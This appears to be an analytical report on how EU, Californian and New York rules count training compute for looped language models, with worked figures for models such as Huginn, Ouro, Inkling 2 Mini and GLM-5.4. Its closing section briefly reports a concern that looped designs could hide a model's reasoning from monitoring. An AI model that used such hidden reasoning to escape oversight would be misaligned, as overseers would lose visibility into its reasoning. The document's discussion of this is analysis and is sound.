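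Under Recital 111, one of the explanatory passages that precede the AI Act's articles, the cumulative amount of training compute covers "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (AI Act Service Desk, *Recital 111*). Developers repeat a block of layers during training to improve the model, so the repeated passes fit this description well.

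The Act also defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, an unofficial copy of the law. This definition doesn't depend on how many weights the developer stores, so the multiplications and additions in every loop count, even though each loop reuses the same weights. Taken literally, "assignment" would also include storing a number in memory, but the usual counting methods leave this out, as do the Commission's worked examples.

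The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus. *Article 51*, a page on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, shows the text as of 27 July 2026 and marks every passage the Omnibus changed, but the 10^25 threshold is unmarked. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware.

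### The Commission's guidelines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, give more detailed instructions. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

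The wording discussed here is from July 2025, and it is unclear whether the Commission has revised the guidelines since. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary from July 2026, gives two other dates for guidelines on the same subject, 28 April and 18 July 2026. These may be mistakes for the 2025 publication, or there may be a newer version. The firm describes the same 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models, so a revision would at least have kept that figure.

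A technical standard could also settle how to count reused layers. But the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet asked the European standards bodies for any standards on general-purpose models.

### Two definitions of training compute

The guidelines' Annex defines "training compute" in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is the "total amount of compute directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model belongs in that class, it is "the cumulative amount of compute used to train the model".

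The first definition therefore applies to the 10^23 criterion, and the second, which is broader, applies to the 10^25 threshold. As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", which includes compute that directly contributes to parameter updates.

Under the broader definition, generating synthetic data can add enough compute to put a model over the threshold. If a model trains on generated text that is not publicly accessible, the provider must count the forward passes that produced it, including those for text the provider later discarded. Suppose the developer of the example model used another model of the same design to write 10 trillion tokens and included the best trillion in its 15 trillion training tokens. With four loops, generating each token takes 260 billion operations, so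 the 10 trillion tokens add 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the 8.1 × 10^24 for training brings the total to 1.07 × 10^25, above the threshold. If the developer calculated the compute from stored parameters instead, the generation would add only 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the total would stay below the threshold.

The provider doesn't have to count the training of the model that wrote the text. But if a developer builds a model from existing weights, the compute that produced those weights counts toward the cumulative total. This includes looped models converted from ordinary ones, such as those of McLeish and colleagues, for which the original training took around nine tenths of the compute.

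The Commission also lists compute that providers may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work
- experiments that improve the model only through what people learn from them
- training parent models used in distillation, or auxiliary models such as reward models
- recomputing activations to save memory

The exclusion for experiments partly settles which jobs to count for a model. Xiong and colleagues could leave out pilot experiments, for instance, but the list has no rule for a run that crashes and restarts.

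Reusing the same weights is a weak argument for treating the later passes through a recurrent block as recomputation. Recomputation repeats a calculation on the same input and gets the same result, while each loop takes the previous loop's output as its input and produces something new. The exclusion also covers only recomputation "to save memory", and the extra loops use memory whenever they receive gradients.

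Under the list, providers "need not" include actual recomputation, so they can choose whether to count it. The example model's developer could report either 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP without recomputation or 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP with it, and only the second figure is above the threshold.

The Commission wants developers to count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision", so the 4-bit multiplications in the first stage of NVIDIA's Dory model would count the same as the 16-bit ones that followed.

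### How the guidelines handle the calculation

Providers may choose any estimation method. The Annex describes two, one based on hardware records and one on the model's architecture. The architectural method starts from a general formula that multiplies the number of full passes in training by the number of operations in each. A full pass is one forward and one backward pass.

This formula works for looped models. If each token counts as one full pass, the example model performs 540 billion operations per pass, and 15 trillion passes give 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The definition of the calculation makes clear that the number of loops run and the number that received gradients both matter, so the provider has to know both.

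The difficulty comes with the shortcut that follows. For "some dense large language models based on the transformer architecture", the Commission allows the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the "total number of model parameters" and D is the number of training tokens. This is the usual 6ND rule under another name. The example model has 40 billion parameters in total, so the shortcut gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

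Whether a looped model may use the shortcut depends on what "some dense" means. Researchers usually call a model dense if it uses all of its weights on every token, unlike a mixture-of-experts model. The example model is dense in this sense, and it is a transformer-based large language model. But the Commission wrote "some", and it offers the formula only as an approximation to the general one. The formula is poorly suited to a model that performs more than twice as many operations as it predicts.

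A footnote limits the formula to large models, which it defines as those whose parameter count is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in their context. The Commission intends this to ensure that the extra compute for comparing tokens in attention is negligible. The footnote appears to contain a mistake, because Kaplan and colleagues, whose paper the guidelines cite, applied the one-twelfth condition to the model's width, not its parameter count. At a context of 131,072 tokens, one twelfth is about 10,900. Any modern language model has more parameters than that, but a model with a width of 8,192 would fail the original condition. The footnote as written therefore excludes practically no models, and correcting it would still not address reused layers.

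The Annex's worked examples don't help with looped models either. They calculate compute for eight unnamed models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, six of them with the shortcut and two from GPU hours. The Annex doesn't say that any of them reuses layers.

The Commission explains in the guidelines that it chose compute as a criterion because compute combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in one figure, and is typically proportional to their product. It set the lower threshold at 10^23 because developers use roughly that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. Looping adds compute without adding parameters. A model with 500 million parameters that looped all its layers four times, with gradients through every loop, would execute 1.2 × 10^23 operations on 10 trillion tokens, while the shortcut would give 3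 × 10^22.

The 10^23 criterion is only indicative, however. The definition of a general-purpose model depends on whether the model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, so a model below 10^23 can meet it and a model above 10^23 can fall outside it. A counting error therefore matters less here than at 10^25, where the presumption depends on the number alone.

### The 30 percent margin

The European Commission accepts any method as long as the provider honestly believes the true figure is within 30 percent of the number it reports. This condition rules out the stored count for most looped models.

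If a model has half of its parameters in a recurrent block that runs twice, and gradients pass through both loops, training takes 1.5 times as many operations as the shortcut gives. The true figure is then 50 percent above the reported one, while the permitted margin is only 30 percent.

With two fully trained loops, the stored count stays within the margin only if the recurrent block holds no more than 30 percent of the parameters. The limit for other loop settings follows from the truncated formula, which counts six operations per parameter for a loop with gradients and two for a loop without:

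| Forward loops | Loops with gradients | Operations executed, relative to stored count, with half the parameters in the block | Largest block within the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.17 | 90% of parameters |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 30% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.83 | 18% |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 10% |

The first row is the exception because a second loop without gradients adds so little compute that the shortcut is accurate enough for nearly any such model.

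Because the margin is a percentage of the reported number, it is wider above the true value than below it. If the true figure for the example model is 8.1 × 10^24, any estimate between about 6.2 × 10^24 and 1.16 × 10^25 is within 30 percent. Five possible estimates compare as follows:

| Method | Reported estimate | True figure relative to the estimate | Within 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored parameters | 3.6 × 10^24 | 125% higher | No |
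| Loops without gradients left out | 6.3 × 10^24 | 29% higher | Yes |
| Truncated formula | 8.1 × 10^24 | equal | Yes |
| Recomputation included | 1.02 × 10^25 | 21% lower | Yes |
| Gradients assumed in all loops | 1.17 × 10^25 | 31% lower | No |

The acceptable range extends above and below 10^25. The guidelines apply the threshold to the provider's estimate, not to the top of its error range, so a developer who carefully estimated 8.1 × 10^24 for the example model would not have to notify the Commission.

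The Commission allows this margin because precise estimates can be hard to obtain, for example before training is complete. Developers shouldn't use it to lower a number they already know. A developer who knows that the true number is 8.1 × 10^24 can't honestly report 6.3 × 10^24 as a best judgement, unless they believe the missing operations don't belong in the count.

### Do loops without gradients count?

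The narrower definition covers only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", so a developer could argue that it excludes loops that run forward without receiving gradients. In the example model, these are loops 1 and 2. Leaving out their forward passes removes 120 billion operations per token, which lowers the total from 8.1 × 10^24 to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The word "directly" must exclude something, and these loops are a reasonable candidate. The software treats their output much like the training text, as an input that the training step can't change. Being necessary for an update also can't be enough to make an operation count, because the Commission lets providers leave out recomputation, which the software needs to calculate the update once it has discarded its activations. Xiong and colleagues found that adding loops without gradients had very little effect on the loss, so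 leaving them out would not hide much capability.

The arguments for including them seem better. The gradient for a weight matrix depends on the matrix's inputs, and in loop 3 those inputs come from the state that loops 1 and 2 produced. A different result from those loops would therefore change every update to the shared weights. Forward operations don't calculate gradients in an ordinary model either, but the Commission's own shortcut counts them as two of its six operations.

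The comparison with recomputation is also weaker than it looks, because recomputation only repeats a calculation that is already in the count. A loop without gradients is computed once, so leaving it out removes that work from the count entirely.

The question is easier for the 10^25 threshold because the broader definition applies. It covers all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, even compute used to generate text that the provider discards. It would be odd to count those forward passes but not the ones that run inside every training step. The general formula also supports counting the passes inside training steps, since it includes all operations performed in a full pass.

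The narrower definition leaves more doubt, but it may matter less often than it seems. It applies to the 10^23 criterion, which the example model exceeds many times over on any count. The Commission's staff may also not distinguish strictly between the two definitions, since the AI Act Service Desk describes both the 10^23 and the 10^25 figures as "cumulative compute" in its answers to common questions.

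Whether loops without gradients count can decide whether a model crosses the upper threshold. If the example model's developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, training would take 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP with all loops counted, which is above the threshold, and 8.4 × 10^24 without the first two, which is below it. The difference grows when more loops run without gradients. With 16 forward loops and gradients through two, training on 15 trillion tokens executes 1.89 × 10^25 operations. Excluding the 14 loops without gradients would reduce the count to 6.3 × 10^24, the same as for four loops with the first two excluded. A developer could then add any number of such loops without raising the count.

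### Notification and appeals

Providers have to estimate their cumulative compute before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. In the notification, they give the amount to two significant figures and describe how they calculated it.

A provider whose first estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring. This matters for looped models because developers sometimes change the number of loops during training. Suppose the example model trained as specified for its first 10 trillion tokens, then switched to eight loops with gradients through four for the last 5 trillion. The first part would take 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP and the second 5.1 × 10^24, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. The developer would have to notify the Commission when it decided on the change. The stored count for the full run would be 3.6 × 10^24 with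 or without the change.

A provider that wrongly applies the shortcut to a looped model and gets a number below the threshold has no reason to notify the Commission, so the Commission does not receive the description of the calculation. It can still discover the error, because providers have to document their assumptions and the Commission may request technical documentation that includes the architecture and the computing resources used. However, providers of open-source models without systemic risk do not have to prepare that documentation, and several of the published looped models have open weights.

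The Commission can consider a model's performance after notification. Article 52(2) lets a provider argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The provider can use benchmark results or forecasts based on scaling analyses to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the architecture and the number of parameters. A developer could also cite the evidence on loss-equivalent parameters, which would be sensible if 100 fully trained loops had taken its model far above 10^25 FLOP with little improvement in its abilities.

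The provider has to supply the evidence and keep meeting its obligations while the Commission reviews it. The Commission also considers how far the model is above the threshold, so a high count makes an exemption harder to get. Reducing the risk through safety measures is not a ground for exemption, because the underlying model still poses that risk.

Article 51(1) also allows the Commission to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP for the stricter rules if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A looped model that performed unusually well for its compute could be designated this way.

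### Modifying another company's model

Many companies continue training a model that someone else has released instead of training one from scratch. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute.

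If the original training and the modification use the same loop settings, any of the counts gives the right answer on this test, including the stored count. For example, if both run four loops with gradients through two, the operations per token cancel out, and the company passes one third of the original compute when it passes one third of the original tokens.

The count matters when a company turns an ordinary model into a looped one. Take an ordinary model with 40 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens with 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Another company keeps 10 billion of the parameters as a prelude and coda and loops the other 30 billion in the same way as the example model. One third of the original compute is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. How much text the company can train on before it reaches that amount depends on what it counts:

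| Count for the modification | Operations per token | Text needed to reach one third |
|---|---|---|
| Stored parameters | 240 billion | 5.0 trillion tokens |
| Only loops with gradients | 420 billion | 2.9 trillion tokens |
| All operations executed | 540 billion | 2.2 trillion tokens |

If the company counts every operation, it reaches the limit after training on 15 percent as much text as the original developer used. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly because it expected the compute for a given modification to grow in proportion to the model's size. Looping raises the compute without changing the size, so the company reaches the limit much sooner with this conversion than it would with ordinary fine-tuning.

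The row for loops with gradients matters for the one-third test. When the original model has no systemic risk, that test uses the narrower definition of training compute, so the doubt about such loops could affect a real decision.

A company makes a different error if it counts its own compute correctly but uses the shortcut for a looped original, because it will then underestimate the original's compute. For the example model, one third of the shortcut's total is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, while one third of the operations executed is 2.7 × 10^24. The company could conclude that it had become a provider after using less than half the compute that the rule requires.

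If the company doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes fixed limits of one third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The example model is in the second group, so its limit is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. With its loop settings, that allows training on about 62 billion tokens, compared with 5 trillion under the normal rule.

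Developers of looped models can prevent this by publishing the average number of loops and the number that received gradients. Without the second figure, a company that knew the example model ran four loops could only place the model's training compute between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP. That range is arguably an estimate, so the fixed limit wouldn't apply, but the guidelines don't say how precise an estimate has to be.

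A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has fewer duties than one that builds a model from scratch, because it has to document only its own changes and training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the EU presumes that the modified model does too, and the company must notify the Commission and meet the stricter obligations.

### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The wording follows Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

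California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model, according to the unofficial copy of the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The explicit mention of reinforcement learning is useful for looped models, because the model runs all its forward loops to generate each answer during this stage.

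The definition has no formula, error margin or list of exclusions, and it doesn't define an operation. Its plain meaning still favours counting the operations executed, since the threshold concerns the "quantity of computing power" that a developer used for training. The law also defines a model weight, as a number that training adjusts, but the threshold doesn't depend on the number of weights.

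This interpretation can determine whether a model counts as a frontier model. With ten times as many parameters, the same loop settings and 20 trillion training tokens, the example model would execute 1.08 × 10^26 operations, enough to make it a frontier model. The stored count would be 4.8 × 10^25, less than half the threshold.

Leaving out the loops without gradients would give 8.4 × 10^25, also below the threshold. But leaving them out has less support in California than in the EU, because SB 53 doesn't require compute to contribute directly to parameter updates. With recomputation, the chips perform the repeated operations during training, and California has no exclusion like the Commission's, so a developer who left those operations out would be relying on common practice.

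SB 53 also doesn't mention the compute used to generate private synthetic data. Generating the data could count as part of training or as preparation for it, so it is uncertain whether this compute belongs in the total under SB 53. The EU expressly includes it.

California has no one-third rule for companies that modify someone else's model. It defines a frontier developer as a person who trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, which suggests that a company counts only its own compute. But the threshold also includes the original training run, and the law doesn't specify whose run that has to be. A company that looped the layers of a model already close to 10^26 operations would need legal advice on whether a little further training made it a frontier developer.

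By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The stored count is simple, but it describes the wrong quantity for a law about computing power. Requiring developers to disclose their loop settings would make an operation count easier to check.

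Any change to the definitions would have to go through the legislature. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust them by regulation, but the amendments that narrowed the bill removed that power, according to a California Assembly analysis.

### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025. That version applied to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

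The first version of the RAISE Act also used the cost of compute to decide which developers it covered. The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that by the time Hochul signed the bill, lawmakers had agreed to replace that test with annual revenue of 500 million dollars. A cost test would have counted repeated loops without any formula, because each pass uses chip time the developer pays for. It would also have counted recomputation and idle chips.

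Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that it brought some key definitions into line with California's and gave rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If New York adopted California's definition of a frontier model, its law also lacks a method for counting training compute. The new office might be able to supply one without waiting for the legislature, depending on its powers.

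The thresholds and definitions compare as follows:

| Text | Threshold | What developers count | Treatment of reused layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 51(2) | 10^25 floating-point operations | Cumulative computation used for training | Not mentioned, but the definition of an operation covers every pass |
| Commission guidelines, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | All compute that contributes to capabilities, minus listed exclusions, within 30% | Not mentioned; the general formula covers every pass, but the shortcut does not |
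| Commission guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, indicative | Compute that directly contributes to parameter updates | Not mentioned; loops without gradients are open to argument |
| Commission guidelines, modified models | One third of the original model's compute | Training compute used for the modification | Not mentioned; matters when the loop settings change |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Not mentioned, and no counting method |
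| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 operations in the first version | Operations used for training, with some final definitions matching California's | Probably the same as in California, unless the new office makes a rule |

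## How far the counts diverge for real models

The choice of count matters much more for some looped models than for others. Training Nanbeige4.2-3B took about 1.6 times as many operations as a count based on its stored parameters gives. For Huginn, the research model that Geiping and colleagues trained in 2025, the factor is 8.5.

Nanbeige is the easier of the two to work out. Gradients flow back through both passes of the model's 22 layers, according to Sebastian Raschka's article on looped models, which 华尔街见闻 published in Chinese translation as *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. The input embedding and the output matrix, which hold about a quarter of the model's 3 billion parameters, are outside the loop.

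With 28 trillion training tokens, the stored count gives 6 × 3 billion × 28 trillion, or 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP. An operation count leaves out the input embedding (about 0.375 billion parameters), counts the output matrix (the same size) once, and counts the 2.25 billion parameters in the layers twice, assuming the developer ran two passes throughout training. That makes about 4.9 billion parameter uses per token, or 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP in total. Doubling the 3 billion in the model's name would give a total 23 percent too high.

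The developers found that a third pass improved the model, but not enough to justify the extra compute. The extra pass would have increased training compute by 46 percent. It would have raised the number of loss-equivalent parameters by only about 20 percent, according to the formula that Xiong and colleagues fitted.

Nanbeige's training compute falls between the lower European threshold of 10^23 FLOP and the upper one of 10^25 under every counting method, so the choice of method doesn't affect its legal position, though it does affect that of some smaller models.

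### Models near the lower European mark

Geiping and colleagues published all the figures that the truncated formula needs: about 1.5 billion parameters used once and 1.5 billion in the recurrent block, an average of 32 loops with gradients through eight, and 795 billion tokens. The counts are:

| Count | Basis | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Stored parameters | 3.0 billion, without embeddings | 1.4 × 10^22 |
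| Equivalent performance | 5.8 billion loss-equivalent parameters | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| Operations, only loops with gradients | 81 billion per token | 6.4 × 10^22 |
| Operations, all loops | 153 billion per token | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Reported chip speeds | about 215 billion per token | 1.7 × 10^23 |

The highest figure is about twelve times the lowest. The equivalent-performance figure is the least certain because it applies Xiong and colleagues' formula to 32 loops, twice the most they tested. Under the formula, Huginn's recurrent block is worth 2.87 separate blocks, close to the ceiling of 3.04, so running more loops would have raised the operation count without changing the equivalent-performance figure much.

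Huginn's training compute is above 10^23 FLOP if all 32 loops count, but below it if the loops without gradients are excluded and only the last eight count. Including attention and the output matrix would raise the lower figure by about 15 percent, which still leaves it short. The European Commission's narrower definition of training compute applies to this threshold, so a developer in Huginn's position could make a serious argument for either answer.

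The two Ouro models of Zhu and colleagues have a simpler structure. They repeat the whole stack of layers, with only the embedding before it and the output matrix after it, so nearly all their parameters are in the loop. Featherless' *Ouro 2.6B mlx bf16*, a hosting company's page for the larger model, gives 7.7 trillion training tokens and a training context of about 4,000 tokens. If gradients flowed through every loop, the totals would depend on the average number of loops as follows:

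| Average loops | Ouro 1.4B | Ouro 2.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the stored count) | 6.5 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^23 |

The larger model is above 10^23 on any of these counts. The smaller one is below 10^23 when compute is counted from stored parameters, but above it when operations are counted and the model averages more than 1.55 loops. Truncated backpropagation would hardly change this. With gradients through only one loop, the smaller model would be at 8.6 × 10^22 for two loops and 1.1 × 10^23 for three. At a width of about 2,000, which is typical for a model of this size, attention could add up to a quarter to the stored-parameter count, which would still be below 10^23.

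The average has to come from the training records, because Ouro has a learned mechanism for varying the number of loops.

Ouro also shows how uncertain an equivalent-performance count can be when it relies on the developer's description. The model description *Ouro-2.6B* compares the larger model with ordinary models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, while the developers' paper compares it with models of 8 billion on most benchmarks. With Ouro's own token count, these comparisons give counts from 1.4 × 10^23 to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. For four loops with gradients, the formula of Xiong and colleagues would give an equivalent size of 6.5 billion parameters and a count of 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP. That count is within the range, but it is weak evidence for any of these figures because the comparison models were trained on different data and for different lengths of time.

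### Active parameters in Inkling 2 Mini

Inkling 2 Mini combines looping with a mixture of experts, and the two affect the count in opposite directions. It stores 26.4 billion parameters but uses only a few billion of them in each pass, some of them three times.

Published descriptions of Inkling 2 Mini give different counts of active parameters. Thinking Machines Lab gives 3.4 billion in the text of its announcement but lists 5.4 billion as "activated" in a table comparing the model with competitors. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) rounds the number to 3 billion, while Ollama's download page, *inkling-2-mini*, uses 5.4 billion and labels the model "26b-a5b". Using 3 billion as N in 6ND gives 18 billion operations per token. Using 5.4 billion gives 32.4 billion, which is 80 percent more.

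The larger number counts the looped weights three times, so the two totals reveal the split between weights used once and weights in the loop. Artificial Analysis reports 3.1 billion distinct weights per text token and 5.4 billion over three passes. If a is the number of parameters used once and b the number in the loop, then

a + b = 3.1 billion

a + 3b = 5.4 billion

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 2b = 2.3 billion, so the loop has 1.15 billion active parameters and the rest of the model has 1.95 billion. Starting from the developer's figure of 3.4 billion instead gives 1.0 billion for the loop and 2.4 billion for the rest.

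The developer's split is more consistent with the model card. According to the summary of the card in TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini*, the middle 12 of the 24 layers run three times, and each extra pass adds about one billion active parameters. The difference may arise because the 3.4 billion figure includes image-processing parameters, which text tokens don't use. The total for text would then be 3.1 + 2 × 1.0 = 5.1 billion, and 5.4 billion would be slightly too high.

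If all 24 layers are the same size, the 12 that run once have as many active parameters as the 12 in the loop, and the developer's split leaves 1.4 billion parameters outside the layers. Some of these may belong to the input embedding, so an exact operation count would need a more detailed breakdown.

The split affects training compute less than the number of passes that received gradients does:

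| Passes with gradients | Operations per token, loop of 1.0 billion | Operations per token, loop of 1.15 billion | Tokens needed to reach 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.4 billion | 32.4 billion | 3.1 trillion |
| 2 | 28.4 billion | 27.8 billion | 3.5 to 3.6 trillion |
| 1 | 24.4 billion | 23.2 billion | 4.1 to 4.3 trillion |

With gradients through all three passes, the split makes no difference, because both versions add up to 5.4 billion. A count based on 3.4 billion parameters would reach 10^23 FLOP only after 4.9 trillion tokens. Even on the highest count, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 309 trillion tokens, far more than any of the other models here trained on. Inkling's own training therefore could not plausibly pass the upper threshold.

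Applying the Commission's shortcut for dense models to all 26.4 billion parameters would produce a larger error in the opposite direction, giving 158 billion operations per token, nearly five times the actual number.

Thinking Machines Lab lists "pruning and healing" among its methods. Pruning removes weights from a trained model, and healing is further training that repairs the damage. A pruned model keeps some of its parent's weights, so the parent's training also belongs in the cumulative count. The Commission's exclusion for distillation concerns models that learn from a parent's output, but a pruned model inherits weights as well.

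The parent's share can easily be larger. Training a parent with 12 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as training Inkling 2 Mini on 44 trillion tokens. The guidelines' list of exclusions also has no discount for weights that the developer later deleted.

Chip-time records would also be hard to interpret for this model, because its developer trained most of the weights in 4-bit format and the last four layers in 8-bit.

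### Two sums for a converted model

A developer can also train an ordinary model first and add the loops later. The training compute is then the sum of the first phase's compute, calculated with the ordinary rule, and the second phase's, calculated with the formula for looped models.

The TinyLlama conversion by McLeish and colleagues shows how large the error can be if an analyst uses only one formula. The original training took about 5.7 billion operations per token on three trillion tokens, and the looped phase took up to 40 billion per token on only 50 billion tokens. Together they used about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP. Applying the looped rate to all the tokens would give 1.2 × 10^23, which is six times too high and would put the model above the lower European threshold when the actual total is below it. Applying the ordinary rate to all of them would give 1.7 × 10^22, only about 9 percent too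 low.

So for a short conversion, ignoring the loops is a smaller error than assuming the model looped from the start. This can change when the looped phase is long, as in NVIDIA's Dory, which looped for a quarter of its tokens.

GLM-5.4 is a far larger conversion. Maier reports that Z.ai made it by continuing to train the finished GLM-5 base model as a looped model, because looped models trained from scratch had tended to fall behind ordinary models given the same budget. The first 26 layers run once, the next 28 run twice and the last 24 run once, for a total of 106 layer passes through 78 layers.

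The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) has the inputs for the first phase. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, and the base model trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. This gives

6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion = 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP

or about two thirds of the upper European threshold.

The second phase requires an assumption about where the active parameters are. If they are spread evenly over the layers, the looped 28 hold 28/78 of the 40 billion, or 14.4 billion, and the other layers hold 25.6 billion. Each token then uses 25.6 + 2 × 14.4 = 54.4 billion parameters, counting repeats. Training takes 326 billion operations per token with gradients through both passes, compared with 240 billion before the conversion. (*GLM-5* gives 80 layers for the original model, not 78. Using 80 would change the result by less than 1 percent.)

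The total depends on how long the second phase lasted, so the next table shows four possible lengths. The last column shows the result of wrongly applying the looped compute count to the first phase too.

| Tokens after conversion | Stored count for both phases | Separate sum for each phase | Looped cost for both phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 7.1 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| 5 trillion | 8.0 × 10^24 | 8.5 × 10^24 | 1.09 × 10^25 |
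| 10 trillion | 9.2 × 10^24 | 1.01 × 10^25 | 1.26 × 10^25 |
| 15 trillion | 1.04 × 10^25 | 1.17 × 10^25 | 1.42 × 10^25 |

With separate sums, GLM-5.4 crosses the threshold after about 9.7 trillion tokens of looped training. With the stored count, it crosses after 13.2 trillion, so the two methods give different legal statuses only between those lengths. The gap is fairly small because only about a third of the model loops, and only twice. Applying the looped compute rate to both phases would put the model over the threshold after 2.2 trillion tokens.

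In Z.ai's test on a 30-billion-parameter model, the looped version used about 10 percent more training compute than the ordinary version. This is weak evidence of how long the flagship's second phase was. If Z.ai made the looped test model by training the ordinary version and then adding a looped phase, and used the same proportion for the flagship, the flagship's second phase would take about 2.1 trillion tokens and bring the total to 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

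But the two versions may have trained on the same number of tokens, with the loops switched on partway through. Each looped token takes 36 percent more compute, so a 10 percent increase overall would mean about 28 percent of the tokens came after the switch. For the flagship, that would be 11 trillion tokens and a total of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. Eleven trillion tokens would be an unusually long conversion, so the shorter phase seems more likely. Both estimates are guesses, because a company can choose very different proportions for a test and for its main model.

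The 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP for the first phase is also too low. GLM-5's developers extended the context from about 4,000 to 200,000 tokens late in base training, which made attention take more compute. The figure also leaves out three rounds of reinforcement learning. If GLM-5.4 had similar rounds after its conversion, generating each token would take about 109 billion operations, compared with 80 billion for the unlooped model.

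GLM-5 also reuses some weights, though it isn't normally called a looped model. It was trained to predict several tokens ahead as well as the next one, using three additional layers that share one set of parameters during training. If the shared layer is about the size of an ordinary one, it has roughly half a billion active parameters, and its two repeated uses add about 6 billion operations per token, or 2.5 percent. The output matrix also runs again for each extra prediction. A count that used each stored weight once would omit these small amounts.

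In GLM-5.4, attention arithmetic doesn't scale with the number of passes as simply as parameter arithmetic does. The model selects a subset of earlier tokens to compare with each new one. Maier explains that the second pass reuses the selection from the first and adds only a 128-token window of its own. Doubling all the attention arithmetic in the looped layers would therefore overestimate the compute, since the selection happens only once. A small gate that controls how much each pass changes the model's state adds a little arithmetic.

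### What outsiders can infer about GPT-6 Astra

Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the news site The Information reported, citing inside sources, that the model used recurrent depth, another name for looping. According to 华尔街见闻, the report also suggested that this design could make some or all of the model's reasoning invisible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of current frontier models' computation graphs, including Astra's, was still within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

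Pachocki was answering a concern about whether people can monitor a model's reasoning. Depth is a sensible measure for that because it limits how many steps a model can carry out in sequence before it has to write something down. It is a much weaker guide to training compute, which also depends on the width of the layers, the number of active experts and the amount of training text.

The reply doesn't even limit how far the stored count could be off. Suppose GPT-4 had 100 layers, so that a newer model could make up to 200 layer passes. All of these models would fit:

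| Distinct layers | How they run | Layer passes | Operations relative to stored count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | all once | 200 | 1 |
| 100 | all twice | 200 | 2 |
| 60 | 20 once, 40 four times | 180 | 3 |

The last column assumes that all layers are the same size and that gradients flow through every pass. An outsider who knows a limit on depth would also need to know how many distinct layers the model has to work out a limit on the error. Pachocki's statement is compatible with some looping or with none.

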